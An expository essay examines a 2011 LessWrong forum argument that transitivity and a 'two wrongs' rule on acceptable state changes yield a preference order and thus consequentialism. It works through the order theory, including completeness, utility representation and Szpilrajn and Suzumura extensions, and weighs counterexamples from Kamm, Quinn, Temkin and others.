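# Does an ordering of states entail consequentialism? The axiomatic argument and its critics

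## The argument and the terms it uses

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right because of how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives. Deontology, its main rival, is the view that some acts are wrong for other reasons, for instance because they break a promise or violate somebody's rights. The two views agree about most of daily life but disagree when a forbidden act would bring about a better result. Much of the dispute is about invented cases of this kind. A more formal argument for consequentialism is based on the pattern that moral judgements form when taken together. According to this argument, judgements that fit a certain pattern rank the ways the world could be, and a morality that provides such a ranking is consequentialist.

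A very short version of this argument appeared in *Rationality Quotes* (June 2011), a monthly thread where members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, posted and debated quotations. The argument starts with a system in which changing state A to state B is either OK or not OK. According to the argument, if "OK" meets a few conditions, the states fall into a preference order, and consequentialism follows immediately.

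### How the argument came up

The exchange began when a member called Jayson_Virissimo quoted the American philosopher Robert Nozick's prediction that cognitive scientists, computer scientists and others would replace philosophers in the study of reliable ways to form beliefs. Will Sawin asked why he should read an earlier, less developed version of the forum's own ideas by someone who was not a consequentialist. Virissimo answered that Nozick's ethics was neither clearly consequentialist nor clearly non-consequentialist. He said it was arguably consequentialism with "side-constraints", limits on what a person may do in pursuit of good results, and that even these could be set aside in extreme circumstances. Then a member called Peterdjones asked who had proved consequentialism.

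Virissimo conceded that nobody had proved consequentialism, though he thought proof was far too much to ask for. Another reply was that consequentialism is right all the same, and that nobody has proved Occam's razor (the maxim that favours simpler explanations) either. Peterdjones kept asking for an argument. The first he got was that people who do not maximise some consistent measure of value are open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee them a loss. He answered that he could avoid this by handling probabilities correctly, and that staying solvent as a gambler had nothing to do with ethics. He also thought it circular to judge moral theories by how much good or bad they lead to, since we use those same theories to define good and bad.

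That last point is serious, and the formal argument is best understood as an attempt to avoid it. The replies in *Rationality Quotes* address the argument's proponent as Will and his main critic as Peter, which suggests that they are Sawin and Peterdjones. Sawin started from a judgement that the deontologist already makes. Suppose she agrees that world A is better than world B. He claimed that there is in general a third world C such that she refuses to move from B to C or from C to A. He turned this into a dialogue with Omega, the forum's stock name for a being of enormous power. Omega offers her a button that changes B into C. She declines because pressing it would be immoral, and Omega presses it anyway. Omega then offers a second button, which will undo the first wrong and also bring about the superior world A. She thinks that sounds wonderful, but again declines on moral grounds.

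The dialogue is hard to assess because it does not explain why the second press would be wrong. Peterdjones could not see why a rule against making the world worse should come with a rule against making it better. Asked for a concrete case, Sawin eventually described a bag of gold that is stolen twice. Manfred, another member, also objected that deontology seemed to be faulted for failing to maximize utility, which deontologists had never claimed it would do.

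Sawin replied that he was using "something along the lines of transitivity". He added that deontology violates the principle that two wrongs don't make a right, which he meant as a rule of logic, or perhaps a "meta-moral" one, rather than the proverb about revenge. Under this rule, if two actions are each wrong, doing one right after the other is wrong too. With enough rules like that, he wrote, you can prove that a preference order exists, and so derive consequentialism.

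### States, transitions and what morality permits

A *state* is a way the world can be at a time. A state in which your bicycle is in your shed differs from one in which it is in your neighbour's shed. Part of the dispute is how much the description of a state should include, above all whether it should include how things came to be as they are.

A *transition* is a change from one state to another by a particular act. You might give your neighbour your bicycle, or he might steal it. If we describe the states only by where the bicycle is, the gift and the theft are different transitions between the same two states.

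In Sawin's version, "OK" means *acceptable*. "A to B is acceptable" means that morality permits changing A into B, but leaves open whether anyone ought to. For example, it is acceptable to lend your neighbour your bicycle and, on an ordinary day, just as acceptable to keep it at home.

*Consequentialism* judges an act by comparing its outcome with the outcomes of the alternatives. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you come across a stranger who has fallen and hurt her leg. A consequentialist compares what will happen if you stop with what will happen if you walk on. To a consequentialist, the promise matters through its effects, such as your friend's annoyance and his readiness to trust you next time. Consequentialism is a family of theories because its definition leaves open what makes an outcome good, and happiness is one answer among several. Sawin defined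 the family very broadly, including any theory on which doing right is making some X.

*Deontology* differs from consequentialism in the kind of reason it gives. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay from the same forum, describes someone who refuses to lie. She may be thinking that people have a right to the truth, or that she swore an oath to be honest, rather than calculating that the lie's expected benefits are too small. A consequentialist might also refuse every time, because in her experience lies backfire. Two people can therefore agree on every verdict they have had to give so far and still hold different theories of why, which matters for an argument that starts from verdicts about what is acceptable.

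A *constraint* is a prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of that kind. Suppose two of your colleagues are each about to lie to a customer, and you could stop both by telling one lie yourself. Someone who wanted to minimize the total number of lies would tell it, but a constraint against lying forbids it.

Constraints need not be absolute. Peterdjones rejected the suggestion that a deontologist must condemn every theft. He thought Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, was right to steal bread, because the duty to keep his sister's children from starving outranked the duty not to steal. On this view, duties conflict and we need some order of priority among them, but a deontologist can have such an order without ranking states of the world. Finding a case where a deontologist would break one of her rules is therefore not enough to refute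 deontology or make her a consequentialist.

### Preferring a state, and a state's being better

Sawin's conclusion uses the phrase "preference order", which can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that different disciplines understand the concept differently. In its most familiar use, a preference order describes one person's preferences. The bicycle thief prefers the state in which your bicycle is in his shed to the state in which it is in yours, and he may prefer a racing bicycle to both. His preferences can be consistent, but that doesn't show that the world is better when he has your bicycle.

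A person can be wrong about which states are *better* and *worse*. The thief can be mistaken about which state is better in a way that he can hardly be mistaken about which one he wants. Consequentialism needs an ordering of states by how good they are, because it says that the goodness of an act's outcomes makes the act right. But accepting such an ordering does not commit someone to consequentialism. A deontologist may think that some outcomes are better than others, and even care a great deal about them, without thinking that their goodness determines what she ought to do.

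The ordering in the 2011 argument is initially neither of these, because it is built from permissions. We rank B at least as high as A whenever it is acceptable to change A into B. If the result is a coherent ranking, we have learned something about the pattern of the permissions, but we still need a reason to read "at least as high as" as "at least as good as".

An agent who prefers A to B may still move from A to B, though people who talk about preference orderings sometimes assume otherwise. The post *a confusion about preference orderings* considers an agent who prefers A to B but likes C best of all, and who can get from A to C only through B. If she can plan at all, she will go to B. Similarly, a homeowner who thinks a half-demolished kitchen is worse than an old one will still demolish the old one because she wants a new one. The post is about rational choice and doesn't discuss moral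 rules, but people could make the same mistake about permissions. Even if B is worse than A, it does not follow without more argument that changing A into B is unacceptable.

### The argument in numbered steps

The copy of the thread on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, is missing the list of conditions that should follow the words "assuming you accept". The three conditions in step 3 are therefore reconstructed, mostly from what Sawin wrote elsewhere in the exchange.

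1. For any two states A and B, changing A into B is either acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The first and last states alone settle which of the two it is. (Unstated. Call this the *endpoint assumption*.)
3. Acceptability meets these conditions:
   - *Reflexivity*: leaving any state as it is is acceptable.
   - *Transitivity*: if A to B and B to C are acceptable, so is A to C.
   - *The two-wrongs rule*: if A to B and B to C are both unacceptable, so is A to C.
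4. Any relation that meets these conditions puts the states in an order, with B at least as high as A whenever A to B is acceptable.
5. A morality whose verdicts follow an ordering of states is consequentialist. (Unstated.)
6. So morality is consequentialist.

The evidence for the three conditions is uneven. Sawin mentions transitivity by name. His two-wrongs principle is about actions that someone performs one after the other, but the version above applies it to pairs of states. This is a substantive change, because a rule about a sequence of actions may have different consequences from a rule about the world's initial and final states. Reflexivity does not appear in the exchange, but it is included here because the usual mathematical definition of this kind of ordering requires it.

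Step 2 is easy to miss because the wording of step 1 already contains it. "Changing A to B is either OK or not OK" allows only one verdict for each pair of states. But if your bicycle moves to your neighbour's shed, most people would give one verdict if you gave it away and another if your neighbour stole it. Someone who wants to keep step 1 has to say either that these two verdicts can somehow be reduced to one, or that the gift and the theft do not really end in the same state.

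Step 5, the "Presto" step, matters more than its length suggests. *Consequentialism* in the strict sense explains why acts are right, whereas Step 5 requires only that the verdicts match some ranking. Philosophers have found ways to make even theories that look like consequentialism's opposite meet this much weaker demand. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, a paper on this practice, gives the example of an absolute constraint against lying, which one can restate, roughly, as the instruction that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

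Sawin later put the claim as a conditional: if the axioms hold, then a consequentialist moral framework is right. He also said that Nozick's view violates them. On this reading, the axioms sort moral theories into those that satisfy them and those that don't. A deontologist whose theory violates them would still need a reason to accept them before she reached step 6. Sawin thought there was one, at least for the two-wrongs rule, because he took it to be closer to logic than to morals. If he was right, the argument has an advantage over the blunter complaint that deontology makes bad things happen, because a deontologist might accept a rule of logic before she sees where it leads. Sawin roughly shared that complaint but did not expect it to convince many deontologists.

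Critics have attacked the argument in three ways. Some deny the conditions in step 3, saying that what morality permits does not combine in the way transitivity and the two-wrongs rule require. Others reject step 2 because they think acceptability belongs to the act, not to the pair of states it joins. Peterdjones made this objection when he replied that any ordering of the states would come from the transitions. Still others would accept the ordering but dispute step 5, as Peterdjones also did when he asked why an ordering should be enough for consequentialism.

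## What the conditions prove about states

None of the three objections is to step 4, the claim that any relation meeting the three conditions puts the states in an order. This claim is mathematical and true, and its short proof shows what a critic gives up by rejecting one condition and keeping the others.

R(A,B) means that going from A to B is acceptable, and can be read as "B ranks at least as high as A". R takes only the two states as arguments, so using it presupposes the endpoint assumption. Reflexivity means that R(A,A) holds for every state A. Under transitivity, R(A,C) holds if R(A,B) and R(B,C) both hold, and under the two-wrongs rule, R(A,C) fails if both of them fail. Different letters may stand for the same state, and one of the proofs below depends on this.

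### Reflexivity and transitivity alone

A *preorder* is a reflexive and transitive relation. It may leave some pairs of states unranked. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) uses the name "quasi-ordering".

Suppose Ruth is looking after her late sister's ring. The will lets her give it to either of her nieces, Mary or Nora. Once a niece has it, Ruth may not take it back, even to give it to the other niece. Until then she may keep it in a drawer or a safe and move it between them as she likes. We can call the four states Drawer, Safe, Mary and Nora.

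Two states *tie* when changes in both directions between them are acceptable. Drawer and Safe tie, because Ruth may move the ring from either place to the other. Every state ties with itself, by reflexivity. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C, by transitivity applied in each direction. The states therefore fall into separate groups of tied states, and all members of a group compare in the same way with any state outside it. For example, Ruth may move the ring from the safe to the drawer and from the drawer to Mary, so by transitivity she may move it from the safe to Mary. This lets us treat each group as a single item. Between two different groups, changes are acceptable in at most one direction, because if they were acceptable in both, the groups would be one group.

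In Ruth's case, Drawer and Safe form one group, and Mary and Nora both rank above it. But it is unacceptable for Ruth to move the ring from Mary to Nora or from Nora to Mary, so neither state ranks at least as high as the other, and the pair is unranked. The ranking is still reflexive and transitive, because once a niece has the ring, the only acceptable thing for Ruth to do is leave it with her.

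An unranked pair of states is easy to confuse with a tie, but you may choose either state when they are tied, whereas neither choice is permitted when they are unranked.

### What the two-wrongs rule adds

The two-wrongs rule, together with reflexivity, rules out unranked pairs. Suppose A and B are unranked, so R(A,B) and R(B,A) both fail. Then going from A to B is wrong, and so is going from B back to A. By the two-wrongs rule, with A as both the first state and the last, R(A,A) fails as well. But R(A,A) holds by reflexivity, so there are no unranked pairs, and the relation is *complete*. In Ruth's case, the rule would make it wrong to leave the ring with Mary just because it is wrong to move it to Nora and wrong to move it back.

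The argument needs the rule to cover round trips, in which the third state is the first one again, though this may look like a trick. If the rule applied only to three different states, it would not give completeness. For example, a morality that forbids every change meets reflexivity and transitivity. It also meets the restricted rule, because if every change is wrong, so is any change made up of two others. Yet it doesn't rank any state against any other.

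An ordering requires transitivity as well as completeness. Suppose there are three states, and every change between them is acceptable except C to A. Then A ties with B, and B ties with C, but C ranks strictly above A. Every pair has a ranking, so completeness holds. The two-wrongs rule also holds, since breaking it would take two unacceptable changes in a row and the example has only one. But transitivity fails, because C to B and B to A are acceptable while C to A is not. The three states can't be placed in a single order, since the two ties would give them all the same rank, and C has to rank above A.

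We can count how much each condition excludes. Among three states there are six possible changes from one state to another, so there are 64 ways to classify each change as acceptable or unacceptable. If we assume reflexivity throughout, 29 of the 64 satisfy transitivity and 19 satisfy the two-wrongs rule. Only 13 satisfy both, and these are the complete orderings of three states. Six of them have no ties, and Davidson and colleagues list these six for the example of timocracy, oligarchy and democracy. Another six have one tied pair. In the remaining one, all three states tie.

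Step 4 is therefore correct, though there are reasons to doubt that acceptability really is transitive or complete.

### The bag of gold

The two-wrongs rule fails in Sawin's example of the stolen gold, in *Rationality Quotes*. In state A, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, has a sack of gold. In B, another member, Yvain, has it. In C, Yudkowsky has it again. Sawin imagined a deontological morality on which it is always wrong to steal the gold from either of them and give it to the other.

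On this morality, the moves from A to B and from B to C are both unacceptable. If a state's description includes only who has the gold, C is the same state as A. The two-wrongs rule then makes it unacceptable to leave the gold with Yudkowsky, which contradicts reflexivity. The proof of completeness uses the same argument. The morality breaks the rule because it leaves "Yudkowsky has the gold" and "Yvain has the gold" unranked.

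If the two states tied in the sense we need here, both thefts would be acceptable. But a deontologist can forbid both thefts and still think the states equally good, since the world seems neither better nor worse for having the gold in one man's house and not the other's.

In another example from the thread, C differs from A. A is today's world. In B, all of Bill Gates's money belongs to Alicorn, another member. C is like A except that everyone also owns a chocolate-chip cookie. Going from A to B violates Gates's rights, and going from B to C violates Alicorn's. Hardly anyone would object to going directly from A to C by handing out cookies.

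This version breaks the two-wrongs rule without relying on reflexivity, but completeness still fails if we assume transitivity. Suppose it were acceptable to go from B to A by giving Gates his money back. Since going from A to C is acceptable, going from B to C would be acceptable too, and it isn't. Now suppose it were acceptable to go from C to B. Since going from A to C is acceptable, going from A to B would be acceptable too, and it isn't. So B is unranked against both A and C.

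That reasoning doesn't depend on money or cookies, so given transitivity, completeness fails whenever the two-wrongs rule does. The earlier proof showed the converse, given reflexivity. Given both conditions, then, the two-wrongs rule for states is equivalent to completeness.

This weakens Sawin's claim that the rule is a matter of logic, at least in its version for states. Completeness requires that, for any two states, changing at least one of them into the other is acceptable. Someone who believes in property rights could see at once that this is a large concession.

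### Giving the states numbers

People who talk about "maximizing" something usually have numbers in mind. In the lecture notes *Preference and Utility* (2018), numbers fit a ranking if x ranks at least as high as y exactly when x's number is at least as large as y's. If we write u(A) for the number of state A, then R(A,B) holds exactly when u(B) ≥ u(A).

Numbers can represent an ordering of states only if the ordering is complete, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. No numbers fit the morality in the gold example, because any numbers we give the two states would make at least one of the thefts acceptable.

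A complete ordering has numbers that fit if the set of states is *countable*, which means that we can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on, perhaps without end, so that each turns up eventually. Dean sketches a proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. We go down the list, giving the first state any number and comparing each new state with those that already have numbers. If it ties with one of them, we give it the same number. If it ranks above them all, we give it a larger number than any so far, and if it ranks below them all, a smaller one. If it falls between two of them, we give it a number between theirs. There is always room without changing any earlier number, because only finitely many states have numbers so far and there is always another number between two different numbers.

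These numbers show only the order of the states. If 0, 1 and 2 fit a ranking of three states, so do 0, 1 and 4. Davidson and colleagues describe a congressman called Wright for whom this is a problem. He has introduced a bill for federal aid to schools, with a clause that denies the money to districts that discriminate by race. He most wants the full bill to pass, then the bill without the clause, and least of all no bill. He thinks the full bill has one chance in three, while the weakened bill is practically certain to pass. He cannot decide what to do from his ranking and these chances alone. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, pressing for the full bill is worth two thirds on average, less than the 1 he can get by giving up the clause. With 0, 1 and 4, it is worth four thirds, so he should press for the full bill. A consequentialist who has to weigh risks therefore needs more than the conditions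 in step 3.

If the set of states is uncountable, there may be no way to assign numbers that match the ordering. The standard counterexample is the *lexicographic* ordering, which works like a dictionary, where we compare words by their first letters and look at the second letters only if the first are the same. The usual argument goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Suppose the smallest gain in a patient's health, which can take any value on a continuous scale, outranks having flowers by his bed, but at equal health the state with flowers ranks higher.

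Dean's proof that no numbers fit this ordering starts by supposing that some do. At each level of health, the state with flowers must have a larger number than the state without, so there is a gap between the two numbers. Any higher level of health, even without flowers, must have a larger number than the lower level with them, so no two gaps overlap. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), which means there are at least as many fractions as levels of health. But the fractions are countable and the levels of health, which form a continuous scale, are not, which is a contradiction.

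Debreu showed that, roughly speaking, numbers can represent an ordering if it is *continuous*, so that states don't jump in rank when they change by tiny amounts. The ordering of patients is not continuous. A patient with flowers ranks below a slightly healthier patient without them, however small the difference in health, but jumps above him when the difference reaches zero.

The 2011 argument can survive this, because step 4 is a claim about order, not quantity. An ordering without numbers can still rank one state above another. The economist Mandler shows that any complete ordering can be expressed as a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, where the first question on which two states differ decides which is higher. But some statements of consequentialism, such as "produce the largest amount of good", assume a quantity, which the conditions do not always provide.

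### Completing an incomplete ranking

If a morality's permissions form only a preorder, it is always mathematically possible to fill the gaps and get a complete ordering. A defender of the argument might therefore hope to do without the two-wrongs rule.

An *extension* of a ranking keeps everything already in it. If B ranked at least as high as A, it still does, and if B ranked strictly above A, it still does. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order, which is a preorder without ties between different states, has an extension that ranks every pair. If some states tie, we can treat each group of tied states as one item, as we did with Ruth's drawer and safe, and then apply his theorem.

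In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura worked out how much consistency a ranking needs for this to be possible. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper about comparing preferences, states his theorem that a relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if it meets a condition now known as *Suzumura consistency*. A relation meets this condition if, in any chain of states where each ranks at least as high as the next, the last never ranks strictly above the first. The condition therefore allows cycles made up entirely of ties but rules out any cycle with a strict step.

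A ranking that violates this condition can't be extended to a complete, transitive ordering. The extension would have to keep the whole chain, so transitivity would put the first state at least as high as the last, but it would also have to keep the last state strictly above the first. The harder half of the theorem is that every ranking that meets the condition can be extended. Bossert (2018), in *Suzumura‐consistent relations*, values the condition because it clearly separates the relations that we can extend in this way from those that we can't.

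We can't complete the earlier example, where A ties with B, B ties with C and C ranks above A, because the two ties form a chain from A to C while C ranks strictly above A. Parent, in *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Norms*, describes two other ways to relax transitivity. Quasi-transitivity requires only the strict rankings to be transitive, and acyclicity requires only that strict rankings never form a cycle. The example has only one strict ranking, so it meets both conditions even though we can't complete it.

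Some rankings that are not transitive meet Suzumura's condition. For example, if B ranks above A, and C above B, but A and C are unranked, we can make the ranking transitive by adding that C ranks above A. But someone who finds transitivity too strong can't avoid it by adopting Suzumura's condition while keeping reflexivity and the two-wrongs rule, because those two already make the relation complete. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, Suzumura's condition forbids C to rank strictly above A. In a complete relation, A must then rank at least as high as C, which is what transitivity requires.

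Parent asks how these conditions affect the logic of obligation. In the systems he studies, you ought to do something in given circumstances if you do it in all the best worlds where those circumstances hold. He finds that the basic laws of obligation are the same whether the ranking of worlds is transitive, meets only one of the weaker conditions, or meets none of them. So a deontologist could accept these laws without conceding that any underlying ranking is transitive.

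For the gold, completing the ranking is easy but has a moral downside. The two states are unranked, so by a corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* we can extend the ranking to put either one strictly above the other. The only other option is to make them tie.

| | Stealing from Yudkowsky for Yvain | Stealing from Yvain for Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The morality in the example | wrong | wrong |
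| "Yudkowsky has it" on top | wrong | acceptable |
| "Yvain has it" on top | acceptable | wrong |
| The two states tie | acceptable | acceptable |

Every complete ordering makes at least one of the thefts acceptable. This is true in general, because an extension keeps every existing permission and, for pairs of states where both changes were wrong, makes at least one of the changes acceptable.

This is why a theorem that seems harmless in economics is not harmless here. If a wine taster hasn't compared two bottles, his ranking has a gap, and filling it need not contradict anything he has said. The gap between the two gold states exists because a deontologist has definite opinions about both thefts, namely that each is wrong, and filling it contradicts at least one of those opinions. She has no reason to accept the completed ordering as her own view.

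Leaving out pairs that are hard to compare avoids the problem only in some cases. Davidson and colleagues do something like this when they consider whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. Their axioms require comparability only within a given set of alternatives, so we can choose a set without such pairs. Among Ruth's states, Drawer, Safe and Mary form a complete ordering, and so do Drawer, Safe and Nora. But when Ruth decides which niece should have the ring, Mary and Nora are both possible outcomes, and a consequentialist who wants to compare them needs both in the same set.

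A change is acceptable on the original preorder exactly when it is acceptable on every complete ordering that extends it. If the preorder permits a change, every extension does too, because extensions keep all the old permissions. If the preorder forbids a change from A to B, then by the corollary some extension ranks A strictly above B and so forbids the change as well. In the table, the ordering with Yudkowsky's state on top forbids the first theft and the one with Yvain's on top forbids the second, so it takes both orderings to forbid both thefts.

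The mathematics also gives no reason to prefer any one of these orderings. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) points out that Szpilrajn's theorem is not constructive, meaning that it guarantees a completed ordering exists without showing how to find one. With two states, we can write out all the completions by hand, as in the table, but we would still need a moral reason to choose which theft to allow.

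## Whether acceptability is transitive and complete

The proofs do not establish whether acceptability meets their conditions. Transitivity is one of these conditions, and completeness follows from the two-wrongs rule if we assume reflexivity. Both are substantial claims about what morality permits, and philosophers have found cases that count against each.

### The rescue and the promise

Kamm's *Supererogation and Obligation* (1985) presents a well-known case against transitivity. An act is *supererogatory* if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires. Kamm's hero gives up a kidney to save a life. Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* retells the story with a collapsing building. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch at a café, and on the way you find someone trapped inside the building. You could save her, but doing so would crush both your arms. You could also walk on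 to lunch, or sit on a bench and do nothing.

Suppose you had only two of these options at a time:

- *Rescue or Nothing*: you may do either, because nobody has to give up both arms.
- *Rescue or Lunch*: you may do either, because a life is a good enough reason to break a lunch date, if you are willing to pay the price.
- *Lunch or Nothing*: you have to go to lunch, because wanting to sit on a bench doesn't excuse breaking a promise.

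You may therefore give up Lunch for Rescue, and Rescue for Nothing, but not Lunch for Nothing. These permissions aren't transitive because they have different grounds. You may give up Lunch for Rescue because that saves a life, and Rescue for Nothing because that spares your arms. Giving up Lunch for Nothing does neither, so neither reason justifies it.

If giving up one outcome for another counts as a change from the first to the second, this has the same pattern as the earlier example, where every change among three states was acceptable except one. In both, only transitivity fails, and extending the ranking can't restore it.

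A defender of transitivity might object to this translation because Kamm compares options that you have at one moment, while Sawin's argument is about changing one state into another. Suppose you turn aside from lunch to attempt the rescue, but at the door you think of your arms and stop. If there is still time for lunch, you may not go and sit on the bench instead. The defender can say that the second change, from Rescue to Nothing, was never acceptable, so the case is no counterexample to transitivity. But that change would have been acceptable if you had made no promise, or if your friend had already gone home. Its acceptability would then depend on more than the two states, contrary to the endpoint assumption.

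Archer (2016), in *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem*, explains why such cases are puzzling. Charlie, a student nurse, is leaving for his final exam when he finds Jane injured on the pavement. She is not in danger, but she will recover sooner if he drives her to hospital than if he waits with her for an ambulance. If he drives her, he will miss the exam and have to wait two months to resit it, so he may permissibly call an ambulance instead. If his own car won't start, he may take his neighbour's without permission to get Jane to hospital, but not just to get to the exam.

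Jane's recovery seems to matter more than the neighbour's rights over her car. So if having to miss the exam is a good enough reason not to help Jane recover, it should also be a good enough reason not to respect the neighbour's rights, but it isn't.

Kamm's explanation, as Archer reports it, is that we judge these acts from three points of view: the overall good, our personal goals and the minimal standards of morality. None of the three takes priority over both of the others. Archer objects that this leaves us without a general account of how reasons make acts permissible, though he admits that this is unlikely to trouble Kamm. He prefers to distinguish how strongly a reason favours an act, how strongly it requires the act and how far it can justify the act. A reason can strongly favour a heroic rescue without strongly requiring it, whereas the reason to keep a promise may favour the act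 less strongly but require it more strongly.

Muñoz objects that both explanations permit too much. Suppose you could save two people from the building by giving up the same two arms. It would be wrong to save only one person. But if saving one person has an even stronger justification than having lunch, as he takes Kamm and Archer to hold, then whatever makes saving one wrong should make lunch wrong too. Lunch is still permissible, though, because you need not give up your arms.

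His own explanation uses *prerogatives*, which can make an act permissible without counting in favour of it. You have a prerogative to do one thing rather than another if it harms you less. Doing nothing harms you less than the rescue does, but no less than going to lunch. You therefore have a prerogative to do nothing rather than carry out the rescue, but not to do nothing rather than go to lunch.

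Comparing harms to the agent doesn't explain every failure of transitivity. In a case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, you could beat up a stranger, Roy, and use his money either to save ten lives or to buy yourself a car. Dorsey thinks you may beat Roy up to save the lives, and that you may buy yourself a car rather than save them, but that you may not beat Roy up for the car. Leaving Roy alone does mean giving up the car, so Muñoz can handle the case only by adding, plausibly, that our prerogatives don't cover violating other people's rights.

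The judgements are harder to give up than any of these explanations. To restore transitivity, someone would have to say that you must lose your arms for a stranger, that you must let her die for the sake of lunch, or that you may break the promise in order to sit on a bench. A demanding consequentialist will say the first, but she can't expect a deontologist to agree before the argument for consequentialism has begun.

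### The self-torturer

Transitivity is also hard to maintain when the options hardly differ. In White's (2017) first example, each doughnut brings some pleasure and negligible harm, but eating a long series of them may not be worth it. He then discusses a sharper case from the philosopher Warren Quinn.

Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Every week he seems to have a good reason to advance. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to 0.

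Quinn's case is about what one man should choose for himself. To make it about moral permission, suppose a doctor turns the dial for a patient who can't decide for himself, and the patient gets the money. If it is acceptable to go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, transitivity implies that it is acceptable to go from 0 to 1,000, even though that would be a terrible thing to do to anyone.

The natural reply is that some of the steps are unacceptable, even if we can't tell which. If the whole series does more harm than $10 million can make up for, then the average step does more harm than $10,000 can make up for, at least if harms and benefits add up. The blog post *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) notes that an extra $10,000 means less to someone who is already rich, so a few steps may be worth taking even if a large number of them are not worth it on average. In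 the post's own version, each notch brings a short burst of euphoria instead of money. A defender of transitivity can then say that every notch, including the first, is not worth taking, because the euphoria doesn't make up for a lifetime of slightly greater pain.

This requires pain to get worse without the sufferer noticing. Someone who thinks a pain is worse only if it feels worse will still find every step harmless. But it is easy to doubt that every step is acceptable, so the self-torturer is a weaker counterexample than Kamm's.

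Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point and stick to it. If he has chosen 15, he should refuse to go to 16, even though the settings alone don't make that step worse than the one before. Applying Quinn's answer to acceptability avoids the disaster, but only by making the acceptability of a change depend on an earlier plan as well as on the change's first and last states.

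### Whether "better than" is transitive

Transitivity is disputed for values as well as for permissions, though it may look safer for values. There it means that if one state is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin contrasts two views of how good an outcome is. On the *Internal Aspects View*, its goodness depends only on its own features. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, it can also depend on what we compare the outcome with, so a consideration may matter in one comparison and not in another.

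One of his examples, discussed in Muñoz's *Sources of transitivity* (2022), is about buying a fireplace. A basic one costs $800, and its comfort seems worth the money. A better one costs $300 more, and the extra comfort seems worth that too. But $1,100 seems too much to spend on any fireplace, so having none seems better than having the $1,100 one, and the three judgements form a cycle.

Temkin leaves open whether we should accept the circle. According to a review of *Rethinking the Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he argues that we must give up something that now seems obvious to us, and that it might be transitivity. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), Shelly Kagan agrees that the beliefs Temkin identifies conflict, but most of the examples don't incline him to give up transitivity, though one involving infinity does.

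John Broome answers more directly that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. Someone who says that Ann is taller than Beth, Beth taller than Clare, and Clare taller than Ann has made a mistake, and we can know this without measuring anyone. Broome thinks the same is true of "better than". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, likewise take transitivity to be valid for every comparative construction in English. If they are right, at least one judgement about the fireplaces is false, though we can't work out which from grammar alone. Temkin denies that transitivity is true by virtue of the meaning of "better than", and the examples are evidence against transitivity only if Broome is wrong about that meaning.

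Handfield gives another reply, which doesn't rest on meaning. *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* argues that even if Temkin is right about comparisons, it doesn't follow that transitivity fails. Suppose we call one person "more fleepish" than another if she is at least two inches taller, and leave other pairs unranked. Nobody has a degree of fleepishness of her own, but the relation is transitive.

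Handfield says that if goodness depends on the available alternatives, we should test transitivity with those alternatives held fixed. Temkin discusses three populations from Derek Parfit's work. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ adds people whose lives are modest but worth living. B has the same people as A+, all equally well off, with more total well-being than A+ but less per person than A. Temkin suggests that A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. But each judgement is about a choice between two populations. When all three are available, we may rank them in a transitive order. If we can, at least one option is no worse than any other, and our choices can follow the ranking.

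This preserves a kind of transitivity that matters for making decisions. But it isn't enough for the 2011 argument, which requires a single verdict on each pair of states, whatever else is available.

Muñoz adds that fixed values don't guarantee transitivity either. Suppose Alan likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. Betty's order is bananas, cherries, apples, and Chico's is cherries, apples, bananas. If one snack is better than another whenever it is better for most people, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples. How good each snack is for each person stays fixed, so the cycle comes from how we combine the three people's interests. Majority rule is a poor way to combine them because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. Muñoz doesn't recommend it, but he leaves open whether a more plausible rule would also produce a cycle. Adding up the interests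 instead restores transitivity, but it is a further moral assumption.

### Better states and permitted changes

Even if "better than" is transitive, permission may not be. Archer points out that "better than" is transitive in Charlie's case. It is best to drive Jane to hospital in the neighbour's car, next best to leave the car alone, and worst to take it for the exam. Permission is still not transitive across these options.

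Muñoz's building shows how this can happen with numbers. He gives each option a weight for the reasons in its favour and another for the prerogative to choose it:

| | Reasons | Prerogative |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Save one person | 5 | 0 |
| Save two people | 10 | 0 |

Muñoz uses "better" to mean only that there is more reason to do something. Saving two is therefore better than saving one, which is better than doing nothing, and this ranking is transitive. You may choose one option over another unless the reasons for the other outweigh the combined reasons and prerogative for yours. You may do nothing instead of saving two, because the reasons (1) and prerogative (10) for doing nothing together outweigh the reasons for saving two (10). You may save one instead of doing nothing, because 5 is more than 1, but you may not save one instead of two, because 5 is less than 10.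 Acceptability is therefore not transitive, since you may go from two to nothing and from nothing to one, but not from two to one.

If a change were acceptable exactly when it made things no worse, acceptability would be transitive because betterness is. But this assumes that acceptability depends only on the goodness of states, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

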